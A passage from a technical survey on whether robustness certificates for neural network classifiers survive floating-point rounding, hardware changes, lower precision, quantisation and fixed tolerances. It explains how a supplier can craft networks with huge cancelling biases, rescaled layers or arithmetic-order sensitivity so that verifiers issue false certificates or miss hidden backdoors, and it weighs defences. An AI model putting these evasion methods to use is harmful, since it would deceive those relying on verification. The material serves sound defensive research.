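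For MNIST, the added bias is one million, and the last hidden layer has 128 neurons, so each score is a sum of 128 products, each with a factor of about a million. Suppose the output weights are about 0.1, with mixed signs. The running total is then typically around a million. At that size, rounding can put each addition off by 0.03 or more, and over 128 additions the error can easily reach a few tenths. The output bias subtracts the large part of the total but leaves the error. Murray reports that the deviation between the floating-point and exact outputs grew by about six orders of magnitude.

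The certifier's calculation barely changes. It computes the Lipschitz constant L from the weight matrices and ignores the biases, because adding a constant shifts the outputs at x and x′ by the same amount. The margin also barely changes, because the two biases nearly cancel in exact arithmetic. The cancellation isn't perfect because a neuron with a bias of one million never switches off, so its ReLU has no effect, but the difference is small. The altered MNIST network is 98.33% accurate and the certifier certifies 9,549 of its test images, compared with 98.40% and 9,574 for the original.

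Murray's change multiplies the rounding errors by about a million but barely changes the slack and the conservatism that normally absorb them. Computing L more accurately would not help, because L is already correct.

Murray then repeated his search from unmodified test images at the standard radii.

| Network | Added bias | Gap between float32 numbers of that size | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
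|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.0625 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.25 | 370 | 7.9% |

The Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The search is incomplete, so the true number of false certificates may be higher. Most certificates survived the search, probably because the enlarged errors are still smaller than most margins. Otherwise, accuracy would have collapsed too. The higher rate for CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, because its bias is the largest and its certified images tend to have smaller margins.

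These are the clearest false certificates in the literature on rounding. Both images in each pair could be ordinary image files, the radii are the ones that people report, and the certifier is formally verified. The method is also crude, and Murray did not try to disguise it. Anyone who prints the parameters would notice biases of a million, particularly as the original networks have no biases.

### A Lipschitz constant of zero

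Numbers too small for the format cause problems too, because they are rounded to zero. This is probably why a certifier by Leino and colleagues computed a constant of 0 for Tobler and colleagues' toy network, whose two weights are about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ and −1.2 × 10⁻³⁸.

Tobler and colleagues attribute the zero to floating-point imprecision without naming the step, which is probably squaring. The constant for this network is the norm of the difference between two weights, about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. A program normally computes a norm by squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root. The square here is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest positive float32 number, so it rounds to 0 and the computed norm is 0.

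For the same network, the exact-arithmetic certifier, which rounds its square roots up, gives a bound of 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is valid but about 10²⁶ times too large. Even a sound program can be inaccurate with numbers this small, though the error is now in the safe direction.

The toy network came from an unusual training run that started with the tiny weights and used two equally tiny training inputs. Every score and every computed gradient came out as 0, so the weights did not change during 100 rounds of training. A supplier could publish such a history as proof that the network had been trained for robustness.

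### What does a dishonest supplier gain?

A supplier who only wants a backdoor doesn't need rounding errors, because a certificate covers only inputs inside the ball. Zombori and colleagues set their trigger at a pixel brightness of 0.05, inside the certified radius of 0.1. If the trigger were 0.2, no image in the ball around a test image would set it off. A sound verifier would then correctly certify the network, and the backdoor would still work for anyone who brightened one pixel by a fifth of the range.

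Rounding lets the supplier hide a trigger within the distance the buyer has been told is safe. It also lets the supplier inflate the network's score. MIPVerify's report implies that the backdoored MNIST network is accurate and robust on 95.62% of the test images, when the true figure is 0. If a contract or regulation set a minimum for that figure, the supplier would have a direct motive to inflate it. Murray's method doesn't help with this, because it makes some certificates false without changing the share of images certified.

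The supplier also needs some control over how the buyer runs the network. The backdoor built by Zombori and colleagues works only if the deployed network adds the bias last. They argue that the supplier can often arrange this, because verification covers the network's structure but not the order of its additions. Szász and colleagues have since built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic.

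### Could such weights arise by accident?

Every network described so far in this section was made by someone looking for a failure. If normal training sometimes produced similar weights, honest teams would be at risk too. The evidence, most of it indirect, suggests that this risk is low.

Part of the evidence comes from noise tests by Zombori and colleagues. A network that depends on large numbers cancelling exactly should fail when its weights change slightly. With random changes of up to 10% in every weight, the original MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.11% to 97.88%, while the backdoored version's dropped to 11.18%. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, MIPVerify computed an adversarial error of 4.37% for the original instead of 4.38%, a net difference of one image in 10,000. By the backward-error bound of Beuzeville and colleagues, float32 rounding in a layer with 784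 inputs is equivalent to changing the weights by at most about a twentieth of that. Random changes are milder than worst-case ones of the same size, but these results are good evidence that the original network contains no delicate cancellation.

Zombori and colleagues give a reason to expect the same of other networks. Training uses noisy gradients and often penalises large weights, so it favours solutions that tolerate small changes. They call very large weights "highly unusual".

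Murray's results support the same conclusion. His floating-point check, which requires the slack to exceed guaranteed error bounds, certifies nothing on the biased networks at the standard radii. On the original MNIST network it certifies 95.50% of the test images, compared with 95.74% for the exact-arithmetic check, so training cannot have left large cancelling values in that network. The check also keeps most of the certificates for his Fashion-MNIST network and both of his handwritten-character networks. But these are favourable examples, because his training method keeps Lipschitz constants small. Networks trained with methods that don't do this could have larger internal values.

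A moderately large bias would do little harm. Near 1,000, float32 numbers are 0.00006 apart, so an error of one rounding step is far smaller than a typical margin. Unscaled inputs are a more plausible way for values in the millions to enter a network by accident. A Unix timestamp, which counts seconds since 1970, is now about 1.8 billion, where float32 numbers are 128 apart. A network that takes raw timestamps and subtracts most of their value in its first layer would have much the same problem as Murray's. Rescaling the inputs first, which is standard practice and which Murray did for his particle-physics data, removes the problem.

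Pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, should not enlarge rounding errors by itself, because each sum then has fewer products to add and a lower worst-case error. Jia and Rinard cite the "not a number" results that MIPVerify gave on pruned networks as a sign that a verifier's errors could be much larger for some networks than for others. These results show that pruning can make a solver fail, but they don't show that it leads to false certificates.

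In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the scores and their rounding errors unchanged. This holds exactly in floating point unless a number becomes too large or too small for the format, because multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent. But rescaling can change the behaviour of a verifier that contains a fixed constant, such as a solver's tolerance of 10⁻⁶, because the constant matters more when the numbers around it are small.

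Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this with the certifier of Leino and colleagues, although the cause was a programming error, not rounding. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, which made the computed Lipschitz constant too low when the weights were small. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved one layer and doubled the next. The certifier eventually reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

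They had to repeat the rescaling many times, which an honest team would have no reason to do. A Lipschitz constant is even less likely to round to zero by accident. TensorFlow, which Leino and colleagues' program uses, replaces float32 results below about 10⁻³⁸ with 0, so a number has to be smaller than about 10⁻¹⁹ for its square to become 0. Trained weights in a layer with 784 inputs are typically around 0.04. Individual weights may shrink to almost nothing during training, but a layer's norm becomes 0 only if all of its weights are that small.

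A reported Lipschitz constant of 0 is also easy to catch. It would mean that the scores never change relative to each other, which is impossible for a network that assigns different classes to different images. No two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in ℓ2 distance, so if a margin differs by 1 between any two of them, its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1/28.

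## Does a certificate survive a change of hardware or precision?

A team may verify a network on a workstation in float64, then deploy it on a GPU in float32 or on a phone in 8-bit integers. The certificate can be false on the new machine even if nobody crafted the weights to exploit rounding errors and the verifier makes no error about the exact scores.

### Why bounding the exact result is not enough

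Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in float64. Float64 can represent the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, but not 2⁵³ + 1, which rounds to 2⁵³. So a program that computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 returns 2⁵³, while one that computes 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) returns the exact sum.

Many verifiers guard against their own rounding with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step. The slides *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) apply this to the sum above. Adding in the first order gives the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4]. The second order needs no rounding, so it gives the single number 2⁵³ + 2. Both intervals contain the exact sum. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the network in the first, the network's result, 2⁵³, lies outside the verifier's interval. If the next step subtracts 2⁵³, the verifier gets 2 and the network gets 0.

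A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain whatever the deployed network computes. Verifiers currently use interval analysis and its variants to guarantee theoretical soundness, but Szász and colleagues prove that, for these methods, theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness.

Interval arithmetic covers the deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same order and format as the network. Rounding never makes the larger of two numbers the smaller, so the verifier's interval then contains the network's computed result as well as the exact one. In practice, the network's order of addition is rarely known during verification.

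### Covering every order

A neuron with 784 inputs has far too many possible orders of addition for a verifier to try them all. If a + b and b + a count as the same, three numbers can be added in 3 ways, and ten numbers in more than 34 million. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness. These counts suggest why, at least for a verifier that needs the tightest interval valid for every order.

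A looser interval is easy to compute, because the worst-case bound for a dot product holds for any order of addition. In the example, each number goes through at most two additions. The bound allows an error of ((1 + u)² − 1) × (2⁵³ + 2), which is just over 2, so the interval is almost exactly [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4]. Murray builds his floating-point check on this bound. But the check then has to assume the worst order at every neuron, even when the library uses a much better one.

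GPUPoly is a version of DeepPoly for GPUs. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) notes that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. GPUPoly widens each term of a sum to the next representable number before adding. According to Murray, its designers claim that the certificate then holds for any order of additions, and he takes that claim as given.

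The widening is enough for the sum above, but doesn't seem to be enough in general. Suppose the terms are 2⁵³ and ten ones. If the verifier adds the ones first, its lower bound is 2⁵³ + 8, even after widening every term. A network that starts from 2⁵³ and adds the ones one at a time gets 2⁵³, which is below that bound. Ordinary training rarely produces weights that lead to sums like this, so the problem matters mainly when someone has deliberately chosen the weights.

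A GPUPoly certificate can also easily refer to the wrong precision. GPUPoly has one mode for networks that run in float64 and another for float32. Murray found that ERAN, the public toolkit that includes GPUPoly, always passes it float64 data, which selects the float64 mode. A user who certifies a float32 network with the standard settings therefore gets a certificate for running that network in float64.

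### Networks that react to their environment

Szász and colleagues exploited this gap with networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and so pass verification in one environment but misbehave in another. They tested several well-known verifiers, and all were vulnerable.

The backdoor that Zombori and colleagues built needs a trigger in the input, such as a bright pixel in one corner. Here, the environment is the trigger, so an attacker doesn't have to touch the input. If the network misbehaves on ordinary images after deployment, the recipient could detect this with an accuracy test on the deployment machine, but not with the same test on the verification machine. A supplier could make detection harder by limiting the misbehaviour to a few inputs.

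The outputs of ordinary networks also depend slightly on the system that runs them. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify that system from small deviations in a language model's output scores. These deviations usually have no visible effect on the response, whereas the networks of Szász and colleagues turn such a deviation into a different predicted class.

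In a set of slides, Szász announces two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of additions. Szász describes them as "uniquely capable" of bounding the numerical errors behind these backdoors, and says the work is being prepared for publication. The slides give no certification rates for ordinary networks, so it isn't clear how much the extra protection lowers those rates.

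Murray's check should in principle also withstand networks that react to the order of additions, since its bound covers every order, but he reports no test on such networks. His guarantee applies to one number format at a time, so a buyer who may run the network in both float32 and float64 would have to certify it for both.

### Innocent changes of machine

Honest teams frequently change the order of additions, often without noticing. Before running a network, some frameworks try several GPU routines and pick the fastest for that hardware and input size. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Schlögl and colleagues identified this auto-tuning as a cause of varying outputs for the same input.

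The condition for a false Lipschitz certificate is the same across two machines as on one, except that the rounding errors at x and its neighbour x′ come from different machines. If both machines use float32 and the weights are ordinary, the two errors are similar in size, which is consistent with the small differences Yao and colleagues measured between GPUs. Moving from a CPU to a GPU should then put about as many test images at risk as staying on the CPU.

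*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that, for single predictions, numerical differences between systems are harmless when the prediction margin is large and become visible only when they change the leading class. Murray allowed for such differences in his search for false certificates. He located decision boundaries with TensorFlow but ran the attacked network in NumPy, where the boundary can be in a slightly different place, so his search moved further out whenever the class had not yet changed.

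Fused operations are mostly harmless. A fused multiply-add computes a product and adds it to a running total with one rounding instead of two, so the worst-case bound still holds. Larger fused routines combine whole layers and may keep intermediate results in a different format. Murray leaves these to future work.

Winograd's method is more than a change of order, because it doesn't compute the original products at all. For a filter with weights g₀, g₁ and g₂ and inputs d₀, d₁ and d₂, one version of it computes

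(d₀ − d₂)g₀ + (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2 + (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

which equals d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ in exact arithmetic. Let the weights be 1, 0 and 0 and the inputs 0.3, 0 and 1,000,000. The ordinary method returns 0.3, since the weight on the large input is zero. Winograd's method first computes 0.3 − 1,000,000, which float32 rounds to −999,999.6875, and ends up with 0.3125. A bound that covers every order of the original products doesn't allow for this error. In an image scaled from 0 to 1, neighbouring inputs never differ this much, so the extra error is small. But it explains why a certifier has to know about the method and not just the format.

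Flushing tiny numbers to zero, as TensorFlow does, is harmless in float32. Each flush causes an error of less than 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. A 784-term dot product has 784 multiplications and 783 additions, so its total error from flushing is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. Later layers would have to multiply this by 10²⁹ before it reached a millionth. Murray shows that slightly larger constants make his check valid with and without flushing, although he hasn't machine-checked this part of the proof. He found that TensorFlow also flushes in float64, with no supported way to turn it off, but not in float16. If a system did flush in float16, where the threshold is 6 × 10⁻⁵, the same dot product could be off by almost 0.1.

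Conversion between software frameworks can cause larger problems, some of which have nothing to do with rounding. *Scalpel* (2025), a test of deep-learning software for cars, traces inconsistent outputs and "not a number" results to mismatched implementations, precision errors and randomness. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reported issues in which software that serves language models gave worse or inconsistent output without crashing, and attributes about 19.4% of them to numerical precision alone. That figure is a share of known faults, so it doesn't measure how often a prediction changes. The findings suggest that after a change of software, a team should check for plain errors before looking at small rounding differences.

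### Fewer digits

GPUs often save time by multiplying in a lower-precision format and adding the products in float32. The error then comes mainly from rounding the inputs and weights to that format. TF32 and float16 both keep 11 significant bits, so rounding can change each factor in a product by a relative 2⁻¹¹, and the product by about 0.1%. With bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, the product can change by about 0.8%. However, bfloat16 has the same range as float32, while float16 overflows above 65,504.

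The table applies this to a dot product with 784 terms. The errors are relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. The typical values for shortened factors assume that the products are equally large and the roundings are independent.

| Arithmetic | Typical error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| float32 throughout | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| TF32 or float16 factors, float32 sums | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
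| bfloat16 factors, float32 sums | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁻³ |
| float16 throughout | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 0.47 |

Adding up in float32 makes a large difference to the worst-case error. "Runs in float16" can describe either the second row or the last, and their worst-case errors differ by a factor of more than 400. In his float16 experiments, Murray rounds every operation to float16. He expects that modelling float32 sums would make sound certification possible at low precision, but he hasn't done this yet.

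These errors allow a very rough estimate of how many float32 certificates such a change puts at risk. For Murray's CIFAR-10 network, about 0.08 images in 10,000 lie within float32 rounding distance of the certification threshold. The typical TF32 error is 15 times the float32 value in the table, and about 170 times the smaller float32 value that Beuzeville and colleagues derive for mean-zero weights. If the affected range of radii grows in proportion, between 1 and 13 images in 10,000 would lie within rounding distance of the threshold in TF32, and between about 10 and 100 in bfloat16. With float16 throughout, the number was about 340. The Lipschitz bound is conservative, which would still protect many of these images.

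A float32 certificate remains good evidence after a switch to TF32, unless the input passed the test only narrowly. In bfloat16 the slack, or the margin by which the input passed, matters more, and it would be sensible to check it for each image. With float16 sums, the certificate by itself guarantees almost nothing, because the possible error in a single neuron is nearly half the sum of its absolute products. Most MNIST images have so much slack that their certificates are probably still true, but nobody has proved it.

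### Integer quantisation

Quantisation replaces the network's numbers with small integers, usually 8-bit, so that it runs on cheaper hardware with less power. The program divides each number by a fixed scale s, rounds to the nearest integer and sets anything outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example with s = 0.1 and integers from 0 to 255, where the integer 10 stands for zero. When converted back, 3.75 becomes 3.8, an error of 0.05, and 30, which is too large for the range, becomes 24.5, an error of 5.5.

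They also show an example where using 4 bits changes the predicted class. For one input, the original network computes 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.63 = 0 for the first class and 0.01 for the second, so it predicts the second. With 4 bits, all values are multiples of 1/15. The weight 0.9 becomes 14/15 and the input 0.7 becomes 11/15, which gives 0.684 − 0.63 = 0.054 for the first class. This rounds to 1/15, or 0.067, so the network predicts the first class.

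With 8 bits the changes are smaller but still far above float32 rounding. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.15 and 0.15 and are typically around 0.04. The values that 8-bit integers can represent are 0.3/255 ≈ 0.0012 apart, so rounding can move each weight by up to 0.0006, or 1.5% of a typical weight. This relative change is about 250,000 times the largest relative error of a float32 rounding.

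The noise tests of Zombori and colleagues suggest that accuracy often stays about the same after changes of this size. But accuracy is measured only on the test images, and a certificate must also hold for every neighbour within the radius, including those closest to the decision boundary. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2019) reports that analysing the real-number network often leads to false conclusions about its quantised versions.

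A few changed classifications can also matter a great deal when a system acts on them repeatedly. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks for ACAS-Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. An 8-bit version could produce flight paths more than 13 miles from the original network's, and in their case study the standard quantisation methods led to a deviation of 65.83 miles. The standard methods also didn't always preserve the original network's classifications on test sets.

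One remedy is to certify the quantised network directly. Quantising only the weights poses no new difficulty, since the certifier can treat the rounded weights as a new network. Quantising the values between layers is harder, because it turns the network into a step function. An arbitrarily small change of input can then move a value by a full step, so the network has no Lipschitz constant. Verifiers based on mixed-integer programs also have a larger problem to solve, because an 8-bit ReLU has 256 pieces instead of two.

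Another remedy is to use a quantised network's classification only when it provably agrees with the original's. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on how confident a quantised network can be when it disagrees with the original. At run time, any classification with confidence above this limit must match the original network's. At lower confidence, the system moves on to a network with more bits. This gave full agreement and used 3.8 times less computation than the original network, on average. A variant that needs even less computation, which combines several low-bit networks and flags doubtful cases, agreed on 99.994% of test inputs.

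A certificate carries over to a quantised network that matches the original on every input, because if the original gives x and all its neighbours the same class, the quantised network does too. As Murray points out, this kind of comparison treats both networks as if they ran in real arithmetic, so it does not account for ordinary rounding errors, but these are tiny compared with the quantisation errors.

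The guarantee has to cover the neighbours as well as the test images. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* does this by finding the lowest precision that preserves the predicted class for all inputs. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* bounds the gap between a network and all its quantised versions up to a chosen coarseness, but only over a finite dataset. This bound can show that an input x in the dataset keeps its class after quantisation, but it doesn't rule out a change of class at a neighbour x′ outside the dataset.

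## Is a small fixed tolerance an adequate fix?

Rounding errors in an ordinary float32 network are tiny, and most certificates have far more room than they need. An obvious remedy is to demand a little extra room before accepting any certificate. This tolerance can take three forms:

- A larger radius. Run the verifier at ε + d but claim only ε. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying a network at 0.1 and claiming 0.09999, so d is 10⁻⁵.
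- A score threshold. Issue the certificate only if the smallest margin in the ball exceeds a constant τ instead of zero. This works with any verifier, because lowering the predicted class's score by τ in the last layer has the same effect.
- A reduced radius. If the certifier computes a radius R̃ for each input, report R̃ − γ.

Jia and Rinard argue against relying on the larger radius or the score threshold, and Jin and colleagues argue against relying on the reduced radius.

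For a Lipschitz certifier, the three forms of tolerance are equivalent. The test m > L·(ε + d) is the same as m > L·ε + L·d, so a radius tolerance of d equals a score threshold of L·d. With L = 5 and d = 10⁻⁵, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Subtracting d from the certifier's largest radius, m/L, also gives the same condition. For a complete verifier, the three forms differ because the true margin doesn't fall at a constant rate as the radius grows.

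### Tolerances inside the solver

Verifiers based on mixed-integer programs already contain tolerances, but these serve another purpose. Rounding can make a point exactly on the edge of a constraint seem to violate it, so the solver accepts violations up to a feasibility tolerance. Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol* gives a default of 10⁻⁶ and an allowed range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻². Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives a default of 10⁻⁵ for variables that must be whole numbers, so 0.00001 counts as 0.

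The whole-number tolerance can cause errors larger than the tolerance itself. In MIPVerify's encoding of a ReLU, the constraint y ≤ u·a forces the output y to 0 when the switch a is 0. If a is 10⁻⁵ instead, y can be as large as 10⁻⁵·u, which is 10⁻⁴ for u = 10. Renan Garcia explains a user's odd result this way in *Unexpected rouding errors* (2015), a thread on Gurobi's user forum. The solver treated a switch as off while the variable it controlled could still reach 0.045. The user had already found that multiplying both sides of the constraint by 100 gave the correct result, although the two forms are mathematically equivalent.

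Both of these tolerances make a verifier more conservative. It certifies an input when the solver finds no adversarial example, and loosening the constraints can only add candidates. This is consistent with the finding of Troxell and colleagues that some verifiers wrongly rejected networks at 99.9% of their true radius. If the program encodes "another class scores at least as high" as a constraint, the feasibility tolerance also acts as a score threshold of about 10⁻⁶.

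Tightening the solver's tolerance would produce more certificates for borderline inputs. For problems on the boundary between having a solution and having none, Gurobi recommends trying a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which often leads the solver to report consistently that no solution exists. In a verifier, that result counts as a certificate.

The solver can also make errors in the unsafe direction. Another default tolerance of 10⁻⁶ determines when a linear program counts as solved. When minimising a margin, the solver may stop even though moving a variable could still lower the margin by up to 10⁻⁶ per unit. If each of 784 pixels can move over a range of 0.2, the true minimum could be lower by up to 784 × 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For problems with whole-number variables, Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says the company cannot prove that the returned solution is truly optimal. The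 false certificates that Jia and Rinard obtained from MIPVerify all came through this solver, so its built-in tolerances are not a sufficient safeguard.

### Tolerances in the verification competition

VNN-COMP applies its tolerance to counterexamples, not to proofs. In the 2025 results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, a correct proof could count as wrong if another verifier found a point with a positive margin below 10⁻⁶. The effect on proofs was similar to a score threshold of 10⁻⁶, but only on problems where a verifier found such a point.

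The 2026 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ no longer counts against proofs. It only protects a verifier whose counterexample gives slightly different outputs on the organisers' machine, so it doesn't make a certificate safer to rely on. Ladner and colleagues add that fixing the software version, the platform and the tolerance makes the verdicts reproducible, but doesn't define a valid counterexample independently of the implementation.

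| Source | What the constant applies to | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, example of a remedy | Radius | 10⁻⁵ |
| Jia and Rinard, allowance for solver errors in their attack | Score | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Jin and colleagues, remedy they attack | Radius | 0.1 |
| Gurobi, default | Violation of a constraint | 10⁻⁶ |
| Gurobi, default | Distance from a whole number | 10⁻⁵ |
| Kaulen and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2025 | Output of a counterexample | 0 or 10⁻⁶ |
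| Ladner and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2026 | Output of a counterexample | 10⁻⁴, without penalty for proofs |

### The case for a tolerance

On an ordinary float32 network, a small fixed tolerance probably works and rejects very few additional certificates. Murray's false certificates for naturally trained float32 networks had radii of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is also a rough estimate of how far rounding can shift the certified radius. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is five times that. The number of certificates it rejects can be estimated from the average rate at which certified accuracy falls as ε grows.

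| Network | Certificates lost per 10,000 images, d = 10⁻⁵ | d = 10⁻⁴ | d = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.07 | 0.7 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 4 | 38 |

At d = 10⁻⁵, the expected loss is less than one certificate across all 30,000 test images. At 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times the estimated shift, it is about five. Actual losses could be several times higher if accuracy falls steeply near the chosen radius, but they would still be small.

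A tolerance would also stop many of the known attacks on ordinary models. In the MNIST example that Jin and colleagues give for a linear classifier, the computed radius is off in the 13th decimal place. For random linear classifiers with up to 30 inputs, they measured errors of around 10⁻¹⁵. Subtracting 10⁻⁹ from the radius would stop their attack in these cases. It isn't clear how large a tolerance their neural networks would need, because Jin and colleagues didn't measure how much the verifiers overestimated the radius.

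Jia and Rinard's attack never overcame a starting margin above 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. A score threshold of 0.001 would therefore probably have stopped it on their two networks, even if they had searched for images that barely passed the stricter test. This assumes the solver's own error stays well below 0.001.

### The attack on a reduced radius

Jin and colleagues report that they can construct a linear classifier and find adversarial examples within R̃ − 0.1, where R̃ is the computed radius. Their classifier has between 20 and 1,000 inputs, each equal to 3.3 × 10⁹. Every weight is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the bias is 3.3 × 10⁹. The error in the computed radius grows with the number of inputs and reaches about 1,000.

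A tolerance of 0.1 has no effect here because the radius is too large. With 1,000 inputs, the products add up to about 11,000, so the bias makes up nearly all of the score. The norm of the weights is 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ × √1000, or about 10⁻⁷, and dividing the score by it gives a radius of about 3 × 10¹⁶. Near this value, float64 numbers are 4 apart, so subtracting 0.1 from the radius gives the same number.

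Nobody would certify a classifier like this in practice, since the radius is about 300,000 times the length of the input vector. The example shows that no fixed γ works for every classifier, but it is weak evidence about whether γ = 10⁻⁵ is adequate for images with pixels between 0 and 1.

The relative error in the example is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so reducing the radius by one part in a trillion would be more than enough. But a fixed relative tolerance fails when large numbers cancel. Suppose w·x is 1,000,000.000001 and the bias is −1,000,000. The exact score is 10⁻⁶, but rounding w·x to float64 can change it by up to 6 × 10⁻¹¹, or 6 parts in 100,000, which is far more than the tolerance. Jin and colleagues note that the error depends on the number of features and operations, and they recommend computing a guaranteed lower bound on each radius instead.

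### Scores have no natural unit

Multiplying the weights and biases of any network's last layer by 2²⁰, about a million, increases every score, margin and Lipschitz constant by the same factor. The rounding errors also grow by that factor, since it is a power of two. The predictions, the exact radii and the relative errors stay the same.

A small fixed tolerance is not an adequate fix, because no single threshold works for every scaling of a network's scores. Suppose the original network's rounding errors reach 10⁻⁶ and the threshold is 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times larger. Multiplying the scores by 2²⁰ raises the errors to about 1, which is 10,000 times the threshold. If the scores are instead divided by 2²⁰, a comfortable margin of 5 shrinks to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ and fails the test, so the network loses its certificates although it classifies every input as before.

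A supplier can exploit this deliberately. Jia and Rinard point out that a factor of 10⁷ can be spread over several layers that each multiply by 10, and that limiting the final scores to between −2 and 2 makes them look ordinary. Dividing the threshold by a typical margin would correct for unintended differences in scale, but it would not help with Murray's biased networks, which have ordinary final scores but hidden values in the millions.

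Using a larger radius, ε + d, avoids the problem with scores, because in exact arithmetic the answer doesn't depend on their scale. However, the effect of a fixed d depends on the scale of the inputs. The linear classifiers that Jin and colleagues trained on MNIST use pixel values from 0 to 255, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ is 255 times smaller relative to the pixel range than for pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

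### A larger radius helps little where the margin is flat

If the smallest margin in the ball falls at rate K as the radius grows from ε to ε + d, a certificate at ε + d guarantees only that the smallest margin within ε is greater than K·d. With K = 5 and d = 10⁻⁵, this bound is 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 50 times a rounding error of 10⁻⁶. With K = 0.001 and the same d, it is 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rounding error.

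Rounding can make a toy network return the wrong class. The network has one input x and two scores, 10 for the first class and 10 + 0.001x for the second. In exact arithmetic, the second class wins whenever x is positive. Between 8 and 16, float32 numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so if x is positive but below about 0.0005, the second score rounds to 10 and ties with the first. A program that breaks ties in favour of the first class then returns the wrong answer.

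Suppose we want to certify x = 0.1001 at ε = 0.1 with a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. The smallest input in the enlarged ball is 0.00009, which is still positive, so an exact verifier issues the certificate. But the network assigns inputs between 0.0001 and 0.0005 to the first class, and the original ball contains these inputs, so the certificate is false despite the tolerance. To prevent this, the tolerance would have to be about 0.0005, or 50 times larger.

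In general, d must exceed the rounding error divided by K. If the error is 10⁻⁶, a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ can fail only where K is below 0.1, so the margin would change by less than 0.03 over a radius of 0.3. Such a small K should be unusual close to a decision boundary in an ordinary network, but a supplier could deliberately design a network to have one.

A loose Lipschitz certifier has more protection because certifying at ε + d requires an extra margin of L·d, and L is usually larger than K. But in the toy network the exact L is only 0.001, so this gains nothing. And if the certifier wrongly computes L as 0, as happened with the toy network of Tobler and colleagues, no value of d helps.

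### When the supplier knows the tolerance

In Murray's biased networks, the rounding errors grow roughly in proportion to the added bias. If the buyer makes the tolerance ten times larger, the supplier can make the bias ten times larger too, until the errors exceed typical margins and the network's accuracy collapses. A safe tolerance would therefore have to be comparable to those margins, and it would also reject most certificates for honestly built networks.

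A small tolerance gives no protection against the backdoor that Zombori and colleagues built. The verifier misses the backdoor and computes the margins of the original network, so most images still pass by as much as usual. Jia and Rinard conclude that "ad hoc patches or parameter tuning can not fix this problem", and the evidence supports them for networks from an untrusted supplier. Their argument also shows that a tolerance alone can't guarantee correct certificates for ordinary networks, although false ones can still be very unlikely.

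### Can a quick test replace a bound?

A buyer could run the network on test images in both float32 and float64 and choose a tolerance well above the largest difference. The comparison would expose Murray's biased networks. Their large biases affect every input, so the scores would differ visibly. It would miss the backdoor, because the pixel that triggers it is 0 in every MNIST image. Even on an image that triggers the backdoor, the two outputs could agree, because the error occurs in the verifier.

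The comparison also measures the rounding error only at the tested input x, not at the other points in the ball. Testing random points in the ball would show typical errors there but not necessarily the largest. Float64 outputs aren't exact either, so when Murray uses this comparison in a proof, he adds a guaranteed bound on the float64 error and checks that no value overflows. The measured difference then replaces part of the error bound at x, but he still needs a calculated bound for the rest of the ball.

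Zombori and colleagues defend against their backdoor by adding small random noise to the weights before verification, which exposes it in about half of all draws. The noise multiplied by the large weight ω must far exceed 1. They used noise of one part in a billion for float64 networks, but in float32, rounding would leave the weights unchanged. One part in a million would be more suitable, since a float32 version of the backdoor would need a weight of at least about 17 million, which the noise would change by up to 17.

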